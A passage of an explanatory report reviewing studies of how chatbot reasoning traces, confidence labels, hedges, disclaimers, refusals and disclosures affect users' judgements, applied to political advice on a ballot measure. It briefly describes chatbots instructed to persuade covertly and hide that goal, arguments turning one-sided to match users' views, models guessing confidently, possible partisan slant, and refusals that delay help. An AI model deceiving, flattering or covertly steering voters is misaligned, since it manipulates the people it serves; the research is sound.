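In their regressions, Palod and colleagues compare every other condition with two-sided explanations. The regressions don't compare the trace with the answer alone, although their claim about traces depends on that comparison.

The researchers ran twelve tests of how people judged the answers, and two were statistically significant. Two-sided explanations led people to make more correct judgements than the answer alone did (p = 0.032) and to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations did (p = 0.017). The researchers report no correction for multiple tests. In a simpler comparison, two-sided explanations raised correct judgements by 7.3 points over the answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so the true benefit could be zero.

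A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent suggests that showing the trace increased acceptance of right answers by between about 2 and 28 points. The change for wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The study therefore found no sign that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it was too small to rule that out.

The choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation may depend on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by about 7 points each. If those rates held elsewhere, traces would lead to more correct decisions whenever the chatbot was right more than about half the time. If accepting a wrong answer did twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the chatbot would need to be right more than about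 two thirds of the time for traces to be the better choice.

### What feels helpful

Participants in the same study also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. Explanations that had nothing to do with R1's reasoning were therefore rated helpful more often than the actual traces.

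When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues report that most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces or summaries were wrong. Traces may therefore have helped because a confusing one served as a warning, which a polished explanation can remove.

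People's prior knowledge also seemed to matter. Among participants who could not solve the problem, judgements were correct 58.9% of the time with the trace, 56.7% with a two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. Participants who said they already knew how to solve it were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. These groups were small, but seeing a list of possible errors may sometimes lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

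### Flawed reasoning about moral questions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested moral judgements, which are closer to political questions than science problems are. Each of the 800 participants saw one everyday situation, described in words and a picture, with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the situation was acceptable. In most cases, the researchers had edited the reasoning to remove an important step, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

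| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and made-up claims fairly well, but most missed the omissions. Some may have filled in the missing step without seeing it as an error, and they were asked only about factual or logical errors. Omissions still matter most in political advice. An argument that goes from "the tax raises $40 million for roads" to "vote yes" leaves out whether the roads need that much money, even though each sentence in it can be true.

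Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models about similar situations and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of it. They used GPT-5.2, one of the six models, as the judge.

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who agreed more with the verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error. Agreement may have made them check less carefully, or they may have agreed because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. The first possibility would be a serious problem for voters who ask a chatbot about a candidate they already like, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

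The researchers also varied the tone. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps") and 40.5% of the time when it was confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Agreement and trust barely changed. A company that tested a more confident style by asking users how much they trusted it would probably see no difference, and would miss that users had become worse at noticing errors.

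### "Thinking" that only states good intentions

Some chatbots display short statements about their aims while the user waits. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested how these displays affect users' impressions. In the study, 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before receiving advice, some saw five seconds of "thinking" about empathy, some saw "thinking" about expertise, and some saw none. GPT-4o wrote the advice from the same instructions in every condition.

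The empathetic display raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7. The expert display raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Participants who saw the expert display often called the chatbot competent in their comments, but they did not rate its competence significantly higher (5.58, compared with 5.19 without a display).

One expert display included a promise to draw on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The instructions for the advice were the same as in the other conditions, but one participant took the display as confirmation that the information came from reliable sources. A chatbot could just as easily display an intention to treat both candidates fairly and then give a slanted answer. Cox and colleagues did not test political advice or measure whether people followed the suggestions,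 but their experiment shows that a small change in what a system displays can make it seem more trustworthy.

### Letting users inspect and edit the reasoning

Most people don't read long traces. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *ReTrace* that one small reasoning model wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for mathematics questions. Their system divides a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and lets the user open each phase to read the original text. In a study, 18 people each used both ReTrace and a plain trace, and they understood the model's strategy better and with less effort when using ReTrace. The problems involved arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic. The researchers do not claim that a trace matches the model's internal workings.

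In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) let people change the model's reasoning as well as read it. Their prototype, Hippo, displays the reasoning as a tree of topics. It pauses so users can supply missing information about themselves, such as a preference or a budget. Users can also add, delete or rewrite any step. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

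Sixteen people tried Hippo and an editable plain-text trace on two personal dilemmas, including whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with money. Their average ratings, out of 7, were as follows:

| Rating | Plain text | Hippo | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | Yes |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | Yes |
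| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | No |

Seven people became more cautious with Hippo and seven became less cautious. One person in the second group said they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback because they had worked on the reasoning. That trust is reasonable if the answer lacked only that feedback, but it could also lead people to overlook a false claim in a part they hadn't edited.

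People rarely changed anything unless Hippo asked them a question. Eleven of the 16 participants said that they rarely or never read the reasoning when they used ordinary chatbots. Asking a voter whether road repairs matter more to them than the cost of the tax is therefore likely to achieve more than showing them the model's reasoning and letting them edit it.

### What carries over to political advice

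None of these experiments tested whether visible reasoning helps people judge advice on how to vote. Most of this evidence concerns problems with one right answer, including Park and colleagues' moral situations, which were labeled with a correct verdict. Pang and colleagues used open dilemmas, but they measured people's impressions rather than the quality of their decisions.

Some of the findings probably carry over to political questions. Long traces will be no easier to read, and missing considerations may be even harder to notice when there is no answer key. People are also unlikely to be any better at judging whether an explanation helped them.

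The benefit of reasoning traces in Palod and colleagues' study may not carry over to political questions. A model failing at a physics problem may go in circles or contradict itself, which a reader can notice without knowing any physics. But political reasoning can be orderly and still reach a conclusion the voter would reject, because it gives too much weight to something they care little about.

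On political questions, unlike physics problems, visible reasoning can show how much weight a recommendation gives to each consideration. Suppose a chatbot scores the effects of Measure K for a voter as +6 for better roads, −3 for the cost to the voter's own household and −2 for the burden on poorer households. The total is +1, so it recommends voting yes. A voter who accepts every fact in the answer but thinks the burden on poorer households should count twice as much would get −1 and vote no. Chatbots rarely give numbers like these, but they could state in one sentence that the recommendation puts better roads ahead of the burden on poorer households, so the voter can see where they disagree.

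A voter can treat the model's visible reasoning as an argument to check, even if it is not faithful to how the model reached its answer. The argument is good if it follows from correct facts and the weight the voter gives each consideration, whatever happened inside the model. Critics of visible reasoning sometimes overlook this use because they treat every explanation as evidence about the model.

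Faithfulness matters for the parts the voter can't check, above all the choice of what to include. Just as Claude read the same debt ratio in two ways, a chatbot might call a candidate's compromises pragmatic or unprincipled depending on the candidate's party, and each description could sound fair by itself. To detect the party's influence, someone would have to change the party, keep the record the same and compare the answers over many cases.

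An editable trace lets a voter run a similar, smaller test. If the voter deletes the step about poorer households and the recommendation stays the same, that step may not have affected it much. One attempt proves little, because a model's answers vary and the same consideration may appear elsewhere in the reasoning. But the voter would learn more from repeating the test than from reading the original trace more closely.

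### The case for two-sided explanations

The best argument for two-sided explanations in politics is that people are poor at noticing what an argument leaves out, and chatbots' arguments can become one-sided when users reveal their views. An explanation that has to include the other side supplies some of what is missing, even if the voter wouldn't notice the gap. This argument doesn't depend on the small differences between conditions that Palod and colleagues found. Two-sided explanations also suit disagreements about values, since the strongest argument against a recommendation often includes the consideration that another voter would weigh more heavily.

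Presenting both sides does not guarantee balance, because the model still chooses the arguments. It can pair a strong case for Measure K with a weak case against it, and the result may look more balanced than an openly one-sided answer. A voter who sees both sides may then feel less need to look elsewhere. The two-sided answer is still usually better than a one-sided one, because even a weak mention of the burden on poorer households gives the voter something to ask about.

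Two-sided explanations can also create unwarranted doubt. In an example from Palod and colleagues' paper, the AI solved an integral correctly, but the case against its answer listed possible mistakes that the AI had not made, such as forgetting to halve a result. The same method, applied to a true statement about where a candidate voted, would list reasons to doubt the public record.

A chatbot should therefore give the arguments for and against supporting Measure K, but cite the text of the measure for the size of the tax. Disputed predictions, such as whether the tax would hurt local shops, are harder to handle. If the chatbot gives two opposing arguments of equal length, users could think the evidence is evenly divided when most of it supports one side.

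## How should an AI adviser say what it does not know?

When a chatbot sets out both sides of a disputed prediction, it also has to convey how strong the evidence is, with a phrase, a label or a number. Its knowledge can fall short in several ways, and the voter needs to respond differently to each, so a general admission that it could be wrong is not enough.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What the chatbot could say about Measure K | What the voter can do |
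|---|---|---|
| A doubtful fact | "I think the tax would raise $40 million a year, but I found no source for that." | Look up the figure |
| Out-of-date information | "The mayor had taken no position as of September 3." | Look for a newer statement |
| Sources that disagree | "The city expects $40 million. A taxpayers' group expects $31 million, because it assumes people will shop elsewhere." | Compare the assumptions |
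| Missing local information | "I found nothing on how the city spent its last road tax." | Ask the city or a local reporter |
| A question evidence cannot settle | "Whether better roads justify the cost to poorer households depends on what you value." | Decide |

A notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't identify which fact might be wrong. It also appears under every answer, so it can't help anyone tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. A single confidence score varies between answers, but a voter who sees a score of 60% can't tell whether the doubt comes from an old page, a dispute between two budget offices or a gap in the local news.

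Out-of-date information is especially hard to flag with a confidence score. For example, most models gave de la Fuente and colleagues the old Arizona ballot deadline. A model that learned the old rule from good sources could give it a high confidence score, and the answer would have been right before the rule changed. A date next to the claim would give the voter a reason to check it again, while a high confidence score would discourage them from checking.

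### What people understand by "85% confident"

Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several switched between meanings during the same interview. If a chatbot makes ten claims about Measure K and marks the answer "85% confident", readers may therefore disagree about what the 85% measures.

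| How the voter reads it | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in every 100 such answers are wrong, so an important one still needs checking |
| The share of the answer that is right | One or two of the ten claims are wrong, and the voter would have to check all ten to find them |
| Agreement among sources | Most sources give the same account, though they may all have copied it from the campaign |
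| A match with the cited source | The answer repeats its source closely, and the source may be wrong |
| Proof of checking | The chatbot has already verified the answer, so the voter can skip that step |

Researchers usually use "confidence" to mean the chance of being right. A confidence of 85% could still apply either to the whole answer or to each claim in it. If an answer made ten claims and each had an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were right would be only about 20% (0.85¹⁰).

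Treating the confidence number as proof that the chatbot checked its answer could do the most harm. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Another planned to use the number to decide how much research to do himself. His plan is sensible if the number is reliable, but he would check least when the chatbot was confident and wrong.

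Interviewees also wanted to know where a score came from, and one suggested marking the parts of an answer that needed checking. For a voter, a sentence such as "three of the four estimates I found are between $35 million and $45 million" would often be more useful than a percentage, because it has only one reasonable meaning and the voter can check it.

### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

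In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested several indicators on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person studied one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. There were six versions of the display:

- no indicator
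- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence about how well supported the answer was

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

Before the reveal, none of the five indicators produced significantly more or less trust than showing nothing. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, produced the least trust of all, slightly less than the plain label and the source icons (by about 0.15 standard deviations).

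The accuracy ratings are more worrying because the confidence indicators affected them about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned the indicators without regard to whether the answers were right. Among people who saw an indicator, right answers got an average rating of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The analysis found no sign that a high-confidence indicator raised the ratings of right answers more than those of wrong ones.

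A well-designed product would put high-confidence labels mostly on correct answers, so the same response from users could be useful. But the labels themselves would have to be accurate, because people in this experiment did very little to distinguish accurate labels from inaccurate ones.

The differences between indicators disappeared once people learned the correct answer, and trust then depended mostly on whether the chatbot had been right. This is only limited evidence against indicators, because people who know the answer no longer need a label to help them guess whether the chatbot is right, and a voter deciding how to fill in a ballot rarely has a correct answer to check against.

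Warren and colleagues also conclude that confident errors reduce trust more than hesitant ones, and suggest that chatbots should err on the side of caution. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low one, and the effect of confidence depended slightly on whether the answer was right. Part of the difference may be because confident answers started with higher ratings and had further to fall. The experiment also did not measure users' decisions, so the result is mainly evidence about a chatbot's reputation. A chatbot that marked everything as low confidence might lose less trust after a mistake, but its labels would be no more informative than a general warning.

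Some of the sentences about support were false. In one version, people read that plant experts agreed with advice to water a snake plant every day, which is wrong. In another, they read that people "in the math world" might disagree about a calculation from Newton's second law. People who saw source icons with such sentences gave the chatbot its highest average rating for providing enough information to judge the answer. Invented claims about the evidence can therefore satisfy people who want to know how well supported an answer is.

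### What models know and what users think they know

The researchers in the label experiment made up the confidence levels. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead used the model's own confidence and tested whether users could infer it from what the model wrote.

To measure a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, researchers read off the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D. For short trivia questions, they had the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbot users normally see an explanation instead of these probabilities, and it may sound equally sure whether the probability is high or low.

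The researchers then compared the model's confidence with people's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. They looked for two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and people's confidence match the actual rate of right answers.
- The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model and people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A user could have good calibration but poor discrimination. If a chatbot were right 60% of the time and a user gave every answer a 60% chance of being right, the user's average confidence would match the chatbot's accuracy, but those estimates wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check.

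In total, 301 people took part, and they overestimated how often the answers were right when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long since replaced. The researchers had chosen questions to cover the full range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People may have overestimated partly because they expected a more typical mix of questions. That wouldn't explain why they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were.

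A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. The three wordings, according to the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025), were "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and each came in three lengths. People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, as one would hope. It also rose with length, even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate.

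Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that a low-confidence answer began with "I am not sure". This is good evidence that a few words can convey a model's confidence to users. It also suggests a problem for political advice, which tends to come with long explanations. Three paragraphs about a doubtful revenue estimate could make it more believable through length alone, so the adviser should state the doubt first and keep the explanation short.

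A designer could also apply the true-or-false method to a sentence such as "Measure K is a good idea" and show voters the probability the model gives to "true", for example as "72% confidence". The number would look just like one for a trivia question, although the political question has no answer key to test it against.

### "I'm not sure, but"

An older experiment is still useful for choosing how to word uncertainty. In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the answers opened with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

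Personal hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% correct), which were not statistically significant. People who answered without AI were correct most often, at 74.2%.

The researchers also estimated people's accuracy separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because the questions were yes-or-no, these estimates show how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

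| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A system that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Personal hedges: an answer without one | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Personal hedges: an answer with one | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges: an answer without one | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal hedges: an answer with one | 83.1% | 52.0% |

People in the impersonal group were more cautious only about answers that carried a hedge, and they accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as people who never saw a hedge. Personal hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system, since they accepted fewer wrong answers even when there was no hedge. They also became less willing to use the system in future. The comparison is rough, because the estimates come from separate exploratory models and each group had fewer than 100 people. But it complicates the paper's conclusion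 that personal wording works better. Impersonal hedges may work better when an adviser needs to cast doubt on one claim but not on the rest of its answer.

People also explained the uncertainty differently depending on the wording. Those who saw impersonal hedges were more likely than those who saw personal ones to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), and less likely to blame the system itself (7.4% against 20.7%). So "I'm not sure" suits cases where a model can't recall a figure, and "it's unclear" those where two budget offices disagree.

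Hedges appeared on answers at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They still helped because people were accepting too many answers from a system that was wrong half the time. If the effects in the table held elsewhere, random personal hedges would improve decisions only when the chatbot was right less than about 74% of the time, and random impersonal hedges only when it was right less than about 57% of the time. For hedges to improve decisions, a more accurate chatbot would have to use them more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

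Kim and colleagues warned regulators against requiring this sort of wording in all cases until there was more research. They also noted that a dishonest developer could add hedges to make false claims more persuasive.

### Do hedges make people check?

Sohn, Hong and Park presented *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* at a workshop in November 2025. They found that people opened a chatbot's citation 70% of the time when its answer included "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. When people opened the citation, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the citation was relevant and 16% of the time if it was unrelated.

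The researchers call the study a pilot, and only six people took part, answering quiz questions in a laboratory. Half of the answers were wrong, so a relevant citation did not guarantee a right answer. The results don't show whether the extra checking led people to accept more right answers.

Some of the figures are also hard to explain. Combining the reported averages suggests that when people didn't open the citation, they accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated link but only about 62% of those with a relevant one. Without seeing the source, they should have had little basis for treating the two differently.

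In the larger medical experiment, by contrast, people in the personal-hedge group opened links no more often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones. But they reported searching the internet themselves more often (34.1%, against 23.0%). This fits Yazan and colleagues' browser records, in which people did most of their checking away from the chatbot's links. A hedge may well prompt checking, but six people are too few to show by how much.

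### Does the model know when it doesn't know?

A chatbot can warn users about a gap only if it detects the gap. Developers have made very uneven progress on this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall by a company that compares AI models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 open-ended questions in it. One of its scores measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

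Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

The denominator also includes partial answers and questions that the model declined. A model that declined every question it couldn't answer would score 0%.

In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, at 4%. The rates for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were 59% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra often guessed when it lacked the answer, even though it had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models.

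The company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with the other scores, it gives an approximate breakdown for two leading models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Per 100 questions, Claude gave about 9 more right answers than Gemini and about 17 more wrong ones. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 24% of Claude's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini's. A voter who can look things up elsewhere would probably do better with Gemini, even though it would leave more than a third of the questions without a full answer. However, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared in late October, Google had released Carbon and Argon only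 to selected users.

These results cover only what a model can recall, so a chatbot that searches the web might do better or worse on a current election. A high rate of guessing also doesn't prove that a model lacks information about its own limits. Steyvers and colleagues found useful information in the internal probabilities of much weaker models, so a model may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answer.

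An AI adviser can also go wrong when it puts its doubt into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models describe likelihoods and uncertainty in ordinary language. The models were generally consistent but poorly calibrated, and they described uncertainty less well than likelihoods. Better statistics alone did not solve the problem. So even if a designer has a good probability for Measure K's revenue, using a fixed table of phrases or the number itself would be safer than letting the model choose between "likely" and "very likely".

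### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots attach the same caution to every answer on a sensitive subject, which does little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the right answer to a drug question gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the wrong one 500 mg, but both ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional.

A patient who follows that advice would be safe either way, but one who doesn't won't learn from it that one of the doses is five times too high. People trusted the medical answers less than the others. Since every medical answer included the disclaimer, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer or the subject made people cautious.

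Some users also discount such warnings. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' study thought the system hedged to avoid responsibility for errors, or because its makers had restricted medical advice. Someone who thinks a warning is there for legal protection has little reason to check the answer.

In Biswas and Lin's data, users questioned answers with disclaimers more often, though perhaps not because of the disclaimers. At best, a disclaimer on every answer probably works like the hedges that Kim and colleagues placed at random, making people a little more cautious about everything. That would help with a chatbot that is often wrong, but with a more accurate one it could lead people to reject more good answers than bad. Users may also stop noticing the disclaimer after many answers, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

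A notice could still help if it is specific to the subject and gives people something to do. For example, "Voting deadlines change, so confirm this one with your county election office" states the risk and what to do about it. This notice would be better if it appeared only beside deadlines.

### Refusals

A refusal to answer an election question is even less clear than a disclaimer. When Claude first declined to tell Mia Taylor whom to vote for, it could have lacked information about the candidates, followed a rule from its maker or believed that only she could make the choice. Each explanation would give her a different reason to go elsewhere or rephrase the question.

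Biswas and Lin found that users are more likely to push back after a refusal, but no experiment described here tests whether refusing election questions leads to better voting decisions. Refusing may often just delay the advice, as it did for Taylor.

The refusal may still be justified. If a chatbot doesn't know a voter's values, declining to choose between candidates is honest, because any recommendation would rest on guesses about those values. But it shouldn't stop there. It could say that it can't decide how much roads should matter to the voter, offer to compare what each side predicts, and mention that it found no record of how the city spent its last road tax. If it is refusing because of a company rule, it should say that too, because voters could otherwise think the evidence is lacking.

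### A policy's effects and its merits

"I'm 70% confident that Measure K is a good idea" could mean that the city will probably finish the repairs, that most economists support the tax, or that the model leans towards voting yes. It could also suggest that a voter who opposes the measure is probably mistaken, as if the fairness of a tax were a fact like its rate.

A chatbot can avoid this by giving probabilities only for claims that events could show to be true or false. For example, it could say "There is about a 70% chance that the city finishes the repairs within five years," because anyone could check after five years. It would not give a probability that the repairs justify the burden on poorer households, because no event would settle that question.

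The distinction affects the recommendation as well as the wording. In the earlier example, a voter scored Measure K at +6 for better roads, −3 for the cost to their own household and −2 for the burden on poorer households. Suppose the roads are worth +6 only if the city finishes all the repairs, which has a 70% chance, and +3 if it finishes half.

| Voter | All repairs finished (70%) | Half finished (30%) | Average |
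|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the burden on poorer households as −2 | +1 | −2 | +0.1 |
| Counts it as −4 | −1 | −4 | −1.9 |

For the voter who counts the burden as −2, passing Measure K has a 70% chance of turning out better than rejecting it, while for the voter who counts it as −4 the chance is zero, even though both accept the same forecast. "70% confident you should vote yes" would therefore be badly wrong for the second voter. It would also overstate the case for the first, whose average outcome is barely above zero because the bad outcome is twice as bad as the good one is good.

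A chatbot can therefore attach a probability to a recommendation, but only once the voter's weights are fixed, and it has to state those weights alongside the probability. The calculation also shows which open questions are worth researching. Better information about the repairs could change the vote of the person who counts the burden as −2, but the other voter would vote no whatever the city's record on repairs and can stop researching it.

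Some philosophers would object that people can be more or less sure of a moral claim, and that it is reasonable to express this as a number. A voter may well be unsure how much the burden on poorer households should count. But that doubt is the voter's own, and the chatbot has no record of past moral predictions against which to judge its percentage. It would do better to show how the answer changes with the weight given to the burden. Here, if the other scores stay the same, the average turns negative once that weight exceeds 2.1.

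Small words can blur the same line. "Measure K may be unfair" sounds like a factual doubt that further research could clear up. "Experts disagree" is just as vague if economists disagree about the effect on shops while voters disagree about who should pay for roads. A clearer answer would keep them apart:

"In August, the city estimated that the tax would raise $40 million a year. Studies of similar taxes disagree about the effect on shops, and I found none from this area. If the repairs go ahead as planned, the choice depends mainly on whether better roads matter more to you than the cost to poorer households. I can't settle that with evidence, but I can show you how your answer would change my recommendation."

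## Should users be told who instructs the system and which way it leans?

A chatbot could give the careful answer about Measure K that ended the last section while working for the campaign behind the measure. A campaign's chatbot can also cite the city's estimate, admit gaps in the evidence and leave the choice to the voter, so the voter would need some information about the adviser as well as its advice. It could come in three forms:

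- **Identity:** "You are talking to an AI."
- **Intent:** "The Yes on K campaign has instructed this chatbot to win your support."
- **Measured lean:** "When testers asked this chatbot about 200 tax measures, it favoured the tax in 140."

The campaign knows the first two and only has to disclose them honestly. The lean may be unintended, so someone has to measure it.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

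*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity and intent disclosures in late July 2026. In the study, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Its instructions were to win support for a given policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

Everyone used the same chatbot, but the researchers varied the labeling across three groups. The first group saw no label. The second saw the EU's "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same badge on a card that also disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method, its orders to hide that goal, and the wording of its main instructions.

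| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing new from the AI label. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label made little difference. An ordinary significance test could not have shown this, because a small or noisy study can miss a large effect. Before collecting data, they decided that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then tested separately whether the label could have reduced or increased persuasion by at least that much, and rejected both possibilities (p = 0.002).

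The 3.7-point margin was fairly generous, at 29% of the shift in the group without a label, but the results support a tighter limit. The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08), so it is unlikely to have cut persuasion by more than about 2 points, or 16% of the shift without a label.

People who saw the instructions silently argued against the chatbot more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it. They didn't leave the chat sooner, but everyone had to complete two rounds. In real life, some people would probably have closed the window.

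### What the experiment leaves open

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal all at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the effect. That instruction may have contributed a great deal. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so disclosure might reduce its chatbot's influence less.

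The researchers also chose issues on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade, and they tested one model with one style of argument. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices. A disclosure of purpose also relies on whoever deploys the chatbot to report it truthfully, so the researchers want these disclosures to be binding and auditable.

Everyone in the experiment, including the group without a label, learned that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", yet attitudes still moved by 12.6 points. Knowing roughly who is behind a message may therefore protect people much less than reading the chatbot's instructions, though the experiment had no comparison group that wasn't told about the campaign.

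The results also don't show that people judged the arguments more accurately. The researchers measured how much attitudes changed, but did not report whether the chatbot's claims were true or whether people resisted its weak arguments more than its strong ones.

### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how warning people about a chatbot's political lean affected its attempts to correct their beliefs. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view and was instructed not to fabricate evidence.

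| Message before the chat | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may be biased, with no direction given | Not significantly different | – |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party's views | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest message also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read it wrote more to the chatbot, argued with it more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

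The message that didn't say which way the system leans was much like the standing disclaimers on many chatbots, and it made no detectable difference. The partisan warning had similar effects with or without a mention of Altman's politics.

Republicans and Democrats read opposite warnings about the same chatbot. Republicans read that its training data leaned left and that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that the data leaned right and that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The warnings used only factual information and real photographs, and their effects on the two parties did not differ significantly. A true but selective disclosure can therefore turn either side against the same chatbot, whichever way it leans.

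### Protection from manipulation, and from facts

Disclosing a campaign's instructions roughly halved the influence of a hidden persuader. Warning people about bias also reduced the influence of a chatbot that was telling them what most economists believe. The effect seems good in the first case and bad in the second, but in both, people may have been resisting a source they had been given a reason to distrust.

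Neither experiment varied whether the chatbot was right, so neither can show that a disclosure makes people better at telling true claims from false ones. If a warning weakened the effect of true and false claims equally, and the chatbot was equally persuasive whether right or wrong, the warning would improve people's beliefs on balance only if the chatbot was wrong more than half the time. That threshold would fall to a third if a false belief did twice as much harm as a true one did good. Most chatbots that voters use are wrong less often than that on simple facts.

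There are two reasons not to count all the lost persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study as harm. First, some of the six beliefs contain value judgements. One is that the federal government should cut spending to balance its budget, as a household would, and someone could believe that without making a factual mistake. Second, it can be reasonable to discount a source that seems to favour the other side, since readers usually can't check every claim.

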